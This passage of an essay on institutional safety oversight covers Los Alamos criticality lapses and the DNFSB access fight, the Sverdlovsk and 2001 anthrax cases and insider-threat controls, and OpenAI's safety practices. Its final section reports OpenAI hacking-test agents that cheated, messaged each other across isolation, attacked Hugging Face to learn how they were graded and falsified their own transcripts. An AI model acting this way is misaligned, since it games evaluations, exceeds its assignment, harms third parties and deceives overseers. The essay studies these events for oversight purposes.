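Los Alamos handles plutonium in a building called PF-4. In August 2011, technicians there risked a criticality accident by placing eight plutonium rods side by side for a photograph. No chain reaction started, but an internal Energy Department report concluded that staff had become "de-sensitized" to the risk of a serious accident, according to *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll*, an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization.

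Between 2005 and 2016, government agencies, outside experts and the laboratory's own staff criticized its criticality safety in more than 40 reports. An article carried by the Las Vegas Review-Journal quoted Douglas Bowen, who worked on criticality safety at the laboratory in the mid-2000s, as saying "we couldn't prove we were safe".

Los Alamos also lost many of its criticality safety engineers, who do the kind of calculation that Feynman and Christy's groups did for Oak Ridge. One manager had called the group an unnecessary expense, according to a former Los Alamos employee writing on the blog Balloon Juice about the Center for Public Integrity's articles. Several senior members were close to retirement anyway, and the others left because they took the remark as a sign that they should go.

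In the first half of 2013 the laboratory recorded 15 violations of its criticality rules, about as many as in all of 2011 or all of 2012, according to a trade press report kept by the Los Alamos Study Group. The board's staff noticed nuclear material stored at a workstation in one room of PF-4, and the laboratory stopped work in that room first. In May the staff reviewed the whole criticality program and found significant breaches of department rules and industry standards.

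On June 27 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused PF-4's main work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons program, reported in *TA-55 Conduct of Operations and Criticality Safety Programmatic Pause* (2013) that he based the decision on discussions with operations staff and on recent assessments. DNFSB (2013) sent its findings to the energy secretary on July 15, adding that some of the problems were long-standing and showed flaws in federal oversight.

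The board therefore did not close PF-4 and had no authority to do so. But its staff spotted the material that led to the first stoppage, and McMillan's "recent assessments" probably included their May review. They also told people outside the laboratory about its failings, which must have made it harder for McMillan to carry on as before.

The pause lasted much longer than expected. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing*, the facility stopped making new plutonium cores for about four years. For the same period, it stopped cutting samples from old cores to check that the weapons in the stockpile would still function. No other American site did either kind of work. Idling the facility cost more than $1 million a day in lost productivity, according to an internal estimate in 2013.

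The board did not cause most of this delay either. Los Alamos struggled to meet basic safety standards, and it needed qualified engineers to show that each operation was safe. At the end of 2013 it calculated that it needed just over 25. In 2017 the board said it needed 27 and had 10, according to a newspaper article quoted on the blog Chemjobber (2017). Even after the four years, DNFSB (2019) found that progress was slow and that the laboratory's improvement plan had no firm deadlines, only goals that managers revised each year.

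### Order 140.1

In May 2018 the Energy Department changed its rules for dealing with the board. DOE (2018) said the new Order 140.1 was meant to make its managers more clearly accountable. The order exempted many facilities and restricted the board's access to drafts, internal deliberations and the meetings where officials discussed them. It also placed new requirements on contractors and defined "public health and safety" to cover only people outside a site's boundary, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA publishes letter to DOE regarding new policy on DNFSB* (2018).

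That definition would have excluded the most likely victims, because a criticality accident like those that killed Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin at Los Alamos endangers the people in the room and hardly anyone outside the site.

The order's exemptions included facilities in Hazard Category 3, where the department expects an accident to do only local harm. The board's staff concluded that the order could limit the board's oversight to 29 percent of the department's defense nuclear facilities (DNFSB, 2018). The board would have had no role at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the underground store for plutonium-contaminated waste in New Mexico. Its technical director also warned that the staff could lose access to the documents in which contractors analyze each building's hazards.

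The board's Republican and Democratic members objected unanimously. They held public hearings and wrote to the congressional committees that control the department's funding and policy, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018). The restrictions were already affecting the board's work by April 2019. Leone (2019) reported in *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* that board member Joyce Connery said that month that staff at one site had twice in a row been unable to get into meetings.

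Congress sided with the board in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which narrowed the secretary's grounds for refusing access and confirmed that the board could see internal deliberations as long as it did not publish them. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and the GAO, the audit agency that had investigated Lockheed's missing documents, found that some of the old restrictions had no basis in law, according to HSToday's *DOE and Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Should Together Strengthen Oversight*. Congress then told the board and the department to write down how they would work together, and they signed an agreement in 2022.

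### A board with one member

The same act of Congress barred members from serving past the end of their terms in most cases, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). This made the board more likely to lose its quorum, the three members it needs to take formal decisions. It lost its quorum in October 2023 and again when Connery retired in early 2025. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, could have stayed on to preserve a quorum, but the board no longer had one, as ExchangeMonitor pointed out.

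Summers left on October 18, 2025. Patricia Lee became the board's only member, with a term that ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Lee was still the only member in July 2026.

After a year without a quorum, the board loses the power to issue formal recommendations, which The Spokesman-Review expected to happen by January 2026. The energy secretary could reject a recommendation but had to explain why in public, which is not required for ordinary advice. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from the department. The inspectors also kept working, and in September 2026 the board's staff reported that the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant had narrowly avoided two accidents the month before, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near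 misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026).

The department began to withdraw the board's access as the board shrank. In July 2025 the board told Congress that it had no refusals to report for the previous six months (DNFSB, 2025). From October, NNSA sites increasingly left the board's requests unanswered. In January 2026 NNSA stopped sending the board regular safety reports from its Nevada site, where it conducts experiments with plutonium, and did not tell the board it was doing so. The next month it cut off the board's access to the site's databases, again without telling the board.

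On March 10, 2026, two senior department officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, instructed site managers to withhold drafts and internal deliberations. Before answering any request that might exceed the board's authority, the managers were to refer it to headquarters and its lawyers. Congress had rejected similar restrictions six years earlier.

McConnell and Sosson argued that the board is an adviser and not a regulator, that its staff had sometimes asked for more than the law allowed, and that the department had to protect the president's confidential deliberations. Their concern about confidentiality is reasonable, since officials may write less frankly if outsiders will read their drafts, but Congress addressed it by forbidding the board to publish such material. They also cited the rule that the board does not oversee the safety of weapons, but not the next sentence of the law,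 which entitles the board to information about weapons. The board has a much stronger legal case because the law lets it decide what access it needs.

In its July report to Congress, DNFSB (2026) called the access problems the most significant in its history and listed eight outright refusals. NNSA had permanently exempted two projects at Pantex from basic nuclear safety requirements, then refused to show the board the technical reviews behind the exemptions because the reviews were for internal use. It had also stopped cooperating with a review of electrical testers at Pantex while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction over them. The reports from Nevada had resumed, but passages that NNSA judged unrelated to a defense nuclear facility were blacked out, so the board could not check those judgments.

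Some officials said the department did not have to answer certain requests because the board had no quorum. The board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. Wright did not respond by the board's May 30 deadline, and the board could then only tell Congress. The dispute was still unresolved in late November, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

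The board is independent of the Energy Department, but the president fills its seats and also oversees the energy secretary. An administration that finds the board inconvenient can leave those seats empty without changing any law.

### Does the board slow the work?

Officials have complained about delay since before the board existed, and its reviews do take time. For the review of the Pantex testers alone, its staff asked for 33 documents from three organizations. Finding documents, attending meetings and answering follow-up questions takes contractors away from building.

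The halt at PF-4, the costliest delay connected with the board's work, is weaker evidence for the complaint than it first appears, because McMillan ordered it and the laboratory's own weaknesses prolonged it. The former employee on Balloon Juice recalled a frustrating two-month wait for the criticality group to analyze the design of a can, but that review was internal to the laboratory. A manager who cuts such a group to save money will make everyone else wait longer.

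It is harder to say how much safety the board adds. Serious accidents at these sites are rare, so a few years without one prove little, and we can't observe what would have happened without the board. Its staff found misplaced nuclear material at PF-4 and faults in the quality checks at Pantex, problems that each site's own managers had failed to correct. But Los Alamos was still badly short of criticality engineers years after the board raised the alarm. In June 2026 PF-4 had its fourth preventable fire since 2023 in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Most of the facility's gloveboxes lack the required automatic fire-suppression systems, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026).

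This record suggests that the board is better at finding problems than at getting them fixed, and reducing its access would not lead to more repairs. A regulator could require repairs, but it could also cause the delays Congress wanted to avoid in 1988.

The department is now moving the other way as it tries to increase production of plutonium cores. In August 2026 it announced that it had revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four more under a program called Project Velocity. It says the changes replace box-ticking with accountability for results. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to find out whether anyone had assessed the safety effects first and how far the contractors had influenced the new rules. They were also concerned that the changes would end standardized reporting of accidents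 and injuries, which would leave outside reviewers with less information.

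## Two anthrax cases: the Sverdlovsk leak and the 2001 letters

Compound 19, a secret military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, had no outside inspectors with the power to publish their findings, as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from the facility and killed at least 66 people. In 2001 anthrax sent through the mail killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. The Soviet deaths resulted from a safety failure, while the American deaths, if the FBI was right, resulted from a failure to control insider risk.

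Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, but people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. The bacterium that causes it forms tough spores. The inhaled form usually kills within days unless the patient promptly gets the right antibiotics, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

### A missing filter and a story about meat

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that the leak occurred because workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines then ran for several hours. No published investigation has confirmed this.

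The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on infected meat. In 1980 Soviet journals reported that people south of the city had eaten or handled infected animals. The story was believable because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle had died of it in the spring of 1979.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years asking to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. The Soviet authorities instead let him talk to doctors who had treated the victims, and in 1988 two of these doctors presented their account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. After those meetings, Meselson and three of his later co-authors thought the doctors' account was plausible but needed more evidence. The four scientists were competent and independent, but the Soviet government controlled what they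 could see.

### How Meselson's team found the source

The team finally reached the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team identified cases without those records. They started with a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government used to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of the dead. They identified 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

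They then worked out where people had been during the day in the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients (coincidentally also the number of deaths). Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

Five patients who neither lived nor worked in that part of the city made it possible to date the leak. They had attended military reserve classes at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday, April 2, and the reservists went home each evening, so they had probably inhaled the spores in the daytime that week.

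The first patient fell ill on April 4. Records from the city's airport showed that between the start of the classes and that first illness, the wind had blown along the strip only on April 2, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. It seldom blew that way during the rest of the month. Livestock had also died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Bad meat could not easily explain why people and sheep had fallen ill along the path of one day's wind.

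One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close by than further away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud of spores spreads sideways as it travels, so it becomes thinner but reaches more people. They calculated that between 0.3 and 3 kilometers from the source, the dose at the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only four.

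The team estimated that the leak released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. They thought their list included most or all of the dead, though other accounts put the toll at about 105 or even 1,000. They could not establish why the spores had escaped or what the facility had been doing with them.

### What the secrecy cost

Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until April 11, nine days after the leak. By the end of that day at least 21 people had died, according to the team's table of cases. The next day the city began sending most suspected patients to a single hospital with a dedicated intensive care unit. Scientific American reports that the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, and that the authorities might have saved more lives if they had known.

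At least 27 of the people who died did not fall ill until April 12 or later, so a warning on April 2 would have left ten days or more to give them antibiotics. Nobody has shown how soon the managers of Compound 19 knew about the leak, but they were in the best position to suspect one when their neighbors began dying.

Some of the city's response was useful. Clinics in the worst-hit district vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible. But the meat story misdirected other efforts. Officials burned uninspected meat at highway checkpoints and put up posters warning about it. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, which would have made sense if families had eaten contaminated meat together. Since the spores had traveled through the air, people who worked beside a patient were at least as likely to need antibiotics. Eighteen of the 77 patients worked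 at one ceramics factory.

The secrecy also prevented other laboratories from learning from the accident. Investigators would ordinarily have asked who removed the filter, whether anyone told the next shift, and why the machines could run without it. Officials at Compound 19 later said they had been developing an anthrax vaccine and knew of no leak. Outsiders could not easily check this, partly because vaccine research can closely resemble weapons research, according to *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*. The Soviet Union also had a strong reason not to admit anything, since it had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

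Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, was president of Russia by 1992. That May a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". Some Russian officials still blame meat, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*.

The people at Compound 19 were exposed to the danger of their own work, as the directors of Naval Reactors are. The compound's apartment blocks housed about 5,000 people, and at least five of the dead lived there. That exposure did not prevent the accident or make the military honest about it.

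### The 2001 letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organizations in New York and Florida. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), 22 people caught anthrax. Five of them died, including two postal workers in Washington and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. The letters imitated the language of Islamist terrorists.

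The spores belonged to the Ames strain. The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had received the strain in 1981 and later shared it with other laboratories. The FBI's investigation of Steven Hatfill, who had worked at USAMRIID from 1997 to 1999, became widely known in August 2002. Investigators assumed at first that anyone with access to the institute's containment laboratories could have taken the strain.

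By 2007 investigators had traced the spores to a single flask, RMR-1029. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where the institute kept it, and the FBI cleared him. Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, had created the flask and looked after it.

The rest of the case against Ivins was circumstantial. He had been alone in the laboratory late at night and on the weekend just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not give investigators a good reason. He feared that the Army would end his vaccine program, which revived after the attacks. The sender used a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, outside a building that housed a sorority Ivins admitted being obsessed with. He took a fatal overdose in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment, so his lawyers never got to challenge this evidence at trial.

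The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science. The letters contained several variants of the bacterium, whose colonies looked different when grown in a dish. Scientists developed tests for four of the variants' mutations and looked for them in samples of the Ames strain from laboratories around the world. The Justice Department considered the match with RMR-1029 conclusive.

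In 2011 the council disagreed, finding that the results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source but did not prove it, and that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, a possibility investigators had not examined rigorously. The instructions for preparing samples were also too vague to ensure that all the laboratories did it the same way.

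Two of the council's other findings weaken the case that only Ivins could have carried out the attacks. The department had ruled out other people with access to the flask partly because they lacked the skill or the opportunity to prepare the spores. But the council could not determine what skill the work required, and it thought the preparation might have taken from two or three days to several months. It did not review the criminal investigation and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. The evidence of his motive and his nights in the laboratory therefore stands, though it is weaker if the flask was not the source.

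### The warning signs in Ivins's records

Even if Ivins was innocent, USAMRIID had let a man with a disturbing history work alone with anthrax at night. In 2009 a federal judge authorized the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of nine, mostly psychiatrists, to study his medical records and suggest how to prevent similar attacks. The panel published its findings in 2011.

The records went back to 1978, two years before the Army hired Ivins, according to CBS News. He had told mental health professionals that he had committed "criminal break-ins", the Arizona Daily Star reported. The Justice Department identified the targets as two of the sorority's houses, where he stole secret material. One of the professionals who treated him noted a history of homicidal threats and plans dating from graduate school.

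The panel concluded that this history should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens. It found that he had kept his illness off his medical forms and that officials had failed to look into conduct that should have worried them (The Washington Times, 2011). Good Morning America reported that the panel also found evidence of his disqualifying behavior was "readily available in the medical record" if anyone had pursued it.

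Officials had some obvious chances to look into Ivins's mental health. Gustavson's *NTI Seminar* describes a talk in which the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten said that Ivins had put question marks on his clearance forms beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder. Nobody asked him what they meant. His therapists had sent letters that should have raised concern, but nobody read them because of their "length and illegibility".

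The panel was not neutral. The Justice Department had requested the review, and the chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had advised the FBI on the anthrax investigation. The panel also found the FBI's case persuasive, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011), and people who already believe a man is a murderer will find his old records more alarming. But the unanswered question marks and unread letters were failures regardless of who sent the anthrax.

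### Why elite groups miss insiders

A colleague of Ivins told an investigator that there was "no way" he had done it. Friends knew him as a family man who wrote funny poems for retirement parties. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) calls this the halo effect, in which people assume that a well-liked colleague is also trustworthy. The guide uses cases from nuclear plants, armies, banks and intelligence agencies to explain why organizations overlook dangerous insiders.

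Casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal. Organizations that regard their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend instead to praise loyalty to keep morale high, and their managers come to believe that only other organizations have traitors. Similarly, according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, debates about the misuse of biology usually assume that the danger comes from people outside legitimate laboratories.

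Elite organizations also rely too heavily on screening people before they join. Bunn and Sagan point out that background checks miss a lot and that some people become dangerous only after years in the job. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant where he had long been a trusted employee. Screening for loyalty would not have excluded Ivins either, since he had no sympathy with America's enemies and his motives, as far as anyone knows, were not political. Bunn and Sagan think he may not have meant to kill anyone and mainly wanted to revive interest in anthrax, though that is a generous reading given that his letters told two senators "you die now".

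Warnings are also useless if they do not reach someone who can act on them. Ivins's therapists knew about his threats and break-ins, while his managers knew that he handled anthrax. Compartmentalization makes this problem worse because it gives people a good reason not to share what they know.

Bunn and Sagan's fullest example is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. Detailed complaints stayed in local files, which the Army destroyed when an officer moved, and every formal evaluation was positive. Investigators had also found his emails to a suspected terrorist, but two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other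 was monitoring him.

Hasan's colleagues were not unusually careless. In a study cited by Bunn and Sagan, 97 percent of people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems had already worried a supervisor or co-worker. Hindsight makes such a figure look more predictive than it is, because many employees worry their colleagues and never sabotage anything. Still, the figure suggests that organizations often have the information they need.

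### Two-person rules, inventories and continuing evaluation

A two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with dangerous material or carrying out a critical step alone. Both people must understand the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. At USAMRIID, such a rule would have prevented Ivins from working alone in the laboratory at night, or at least required him to break it to do so. The rule is expensive because overnight experiments need two qualified people instead of one.

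The rule also fails if both people cooperate. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from a bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault took two managers, by kidnapping both managers' families. About a tenth of the crimes in one database of insider crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite involved more than one insider. A second person may also keep quiet, as the physicists watching Louis Slotin did at Los Alamos.

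Inventory control means recording what material exists, where it is and who has handled it, then checking the records against the actual stock. It works well for uranium or documents, but bacteria are harder to track because they multiply. The National Research Council found that if the spores in the letters did come from RMR-1029, the sender must have taken some and grown more. A tiny amount would have been enough, so measuring the liquid left in the flask would probably not have revealed the theft. Inventories are still useful after a theft, because good records of who could reach each flask might have cleared Hatfill sooner. But someone other than the scientist in charge of the material needs to check the records.

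Continuing evaluation means regularly checking whether people are still fit for their access. It can include background checks, medical reviews and reports from colleagues. This measure might have caught Ivins's decline, but it depends on people's willingness to report a friend. It can also fail when the insider knows how it works. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone suspected him.

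Anthrax was already on the United States' list of regulated germs and toxins in 1997, according to *Pathogen Security*. After the attacks, Congress extended the rules to everyone who possessed these materials. Anyone who wants access must now submit fingerprints and a form for the FBI to check, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*. A check of criminal records would probably not have stopped Ivins, because he had confessed his break-ins to therapists and not to the police. In 2012 the government began requiring laboratories to assess people's suitability before giving them access to the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and to keep assessing them afterwards.

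Culp argues in *Lessons not learned* that this response was mostly cosmetic. Two expert panels had looked at insider threats in biology and seen no need for intrusive monitoring of microbiologists doing unclassified research. Culp thinks microbiologists should face the same scrutiny as people who work with nuclear weapons.

### The cost to good staff and to dissent

The main objection to closer scrutiny is that it drives good people away. Few scientists want an employer to read their psychiatric records, and those with other offers can leave. Schouten warned that a shortage of skilled workers already adds to insider risk, because it leaves laboratories with less qualified staff and lower morale. Too much scrutiny could worsen that shortage and so increase insider risk.

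It would also fall mostly on innocent people. The FBI looked into 1,040 people during the anthrax investigation, more than 400 of them in depth, and accused one. No member of the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel believed that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), so a laboratory can't just refuse to hire a certain type of person. One guide, *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, tells staff to watch their colleagues for depression and high stress as well as aggression. Many harmless people are depressed or stressed, and if they could lose their access by admitting it, they will hide it and may avoid treatment.

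These drawbacks are a reason to choose security measures carefully. Bunn and Sagan want organizations to drop pointless security rules, since people who think some rules are senseless start ignoring the others. They also recommend treating employees well. In the study of computer sabotage, 92 percent of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Fair complaint procedures and restraints on bullying managers have smaller drawbacks, and they make a laboratory a better place to work.

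The danger to dissent is harder to remove. Schouten described insiders who turn on their employers as "grievance collectors", and a person who keeps raising safety problems can look like one. The Lockheed employees who reported missing documents in 1986 reportedly suffered abuse and lost their posts, and disputed dismissals at the AI company OpenAI later raised similar suspicions of retaliation. Bunn and Sagan recommend rewarding people who find security weaknesses, but a manager who feels threatened by a critic is unlikely to do so.

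Two-person rules and inventories are safer in this respect because they apply to everyone. Continuing evaluation requires someone to judge a colleague's character, and in a small, secret team that may be the leader the colleague has criticized. Someone outside the project should therefore decide whether a person loses access, after hearing that person's safety complaints.

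## OpenAI: closed projects, an outside investigation and three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers said they had been doing their jobs. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of an attack by its own AI agents, and one was the technical contact for the outside investigators. By then OpenAI had been closing off parts of its research, even from its own staff, for about two years.

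### Information tenting

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used "information tenting", a form of compartmentalization, to limit how many employees knew about its most sensitive work. While the company was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, only employees inside the project's "tent" could discuss it in shared offices. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers with no connection to the internet. Staff complained that people had access to either everything or nothing.

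Telling staff either everything or nothing about a project can be safer than giving them partial knowledge, as the Army did at Oak Ridge. Those who are told everything can talk freely with each other, as the scientists at Los Alamos could. But safety researchers can't ask about a project they have never heard of, so a lot depends on how early the company includes them.

A later secret concerned safety more directly. On September 1, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported on a secret technique behind Astra, OpenAI's newest model. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) says the concern was about OpenAI's ability to monitor the model. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A person or another program can read it and may catch a model planning to cheat, but only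 if the model reasons in text that people can follow.

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, later discussed the article in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They refer to "supposed new, less monitorable architectures", which doesn't confirm that Astra has one. But they also say that Tomek Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models, so the drop seems to have been real. The technique is what a competitor would most like to copy, but a reviewer would need to know about it to judge whether reading the model's reasoning still works.

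### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW repeated the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without asking OpenAI for comment, and later said it should have asked. On August 18 a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

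The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. The Financial Times reported that these people work within existing teams, and OpenAI added that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is whether several leaders with the same boss still amount to a team.

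Spreading safety work out has good arguments behind it. As TNW points out, a central risk office can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and specialists who sit with engineers learn more about what the engineers are building. Admiral Bowman spread safety work across Naval Reactors for similar reasons, but he also kept a small section to consider reactor safety as a whole. Jain's job could serve the same purpose at OpenAI if she sees all the assessments and can stop a project.

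In early August, after the reorganization, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. This early evidence is mildly encouraging, because it shows that someone was still measuring the danger and that someone acted on it. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so it is hard to tell whether the new arrangement produced it. Staff who had watched the company dissolve two earlier safety groups, its superalignment and AGI readiness teams, also had reason to be skeptical.

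### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI models that work through a task on their own over many steps. Each agent had to break into a piece of software by exploiting a particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be broken into in the required way. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so they found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By July 11, roughly 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts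 AI models and data for other developers.

The agents seem to have been looking for information about how OpenAI scored the exercises. They had already worked out the answers they were supposed to capture, but they believed the scoring program would read their records and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without the attack. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

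About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so customers and outside researchers had no chance to observe its behavior beforehand. OpenAI's staff did have some warning, because agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. On July 28, 2026, it published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate an incident like this one. The next day, it reached an agreement with OpenAI to conduct such an investigation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organization.

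The agreement's seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how far they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the exercises had contributed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI and METR originally planned a two-day visit. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents had thought and done. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in, so they could not show what a typical agent was like. METR pointed out gaps in the data in its drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts selected by a simpler rule. METR checked this set by picking 100 messages at random and checking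 whether it included the agents that had written them. It concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the main message board.

The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But the investigators could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not test the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The company said its own researchers had no access to it either.

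METR published its findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance. It concluded that the agents had worked together on a large scale, often taking on tasks that other agents assigned them, and had joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assignment. Some had accepted a greater risk of failing their own exercise to gather information for the group.

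The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious experiments. It could not rule out that some agents had falsified records without being detected. Investigators rely on transcripts much as SUBSAFE relies on signed work records, and an agent that can alter its transcript can mislead anyone who reads it later.

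The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. METR warned that its AI readers made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and might have lied. It did not catch any of them lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

This was a real external audit, far more searching than the public normally gets after an accident at a private company, but OpenAI decided what it covered. The investigators could not examine whether the company's safeguards had worked, how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The agreement also excluded events after July 13, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general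 description of the terms. It withheld some details of how the research model was trained and used, though METR said nothing else important to its conclusions was missing.

METR depends on companies to invite it in. It acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from admitting investigators, and that this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. The GAO had less reason to worry about this when it examined Naval Reactors, because it did not need the Navy's invitation.

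The arrangement worked as well as it did partly because OpenAI's staff were willing to help. To ask for better data, METR relied on people who knew what data existed. Korbak was its technical point of contact.

### What happened to Korbak, Balesni and Wang

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the newspaper reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

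Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. Mikita Balesni worked on the same subject and on tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. Like Korbak, he had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. He helped found Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, before joining OpenAI. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and then co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The letter also credits her with the term "pacing", which spread through a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

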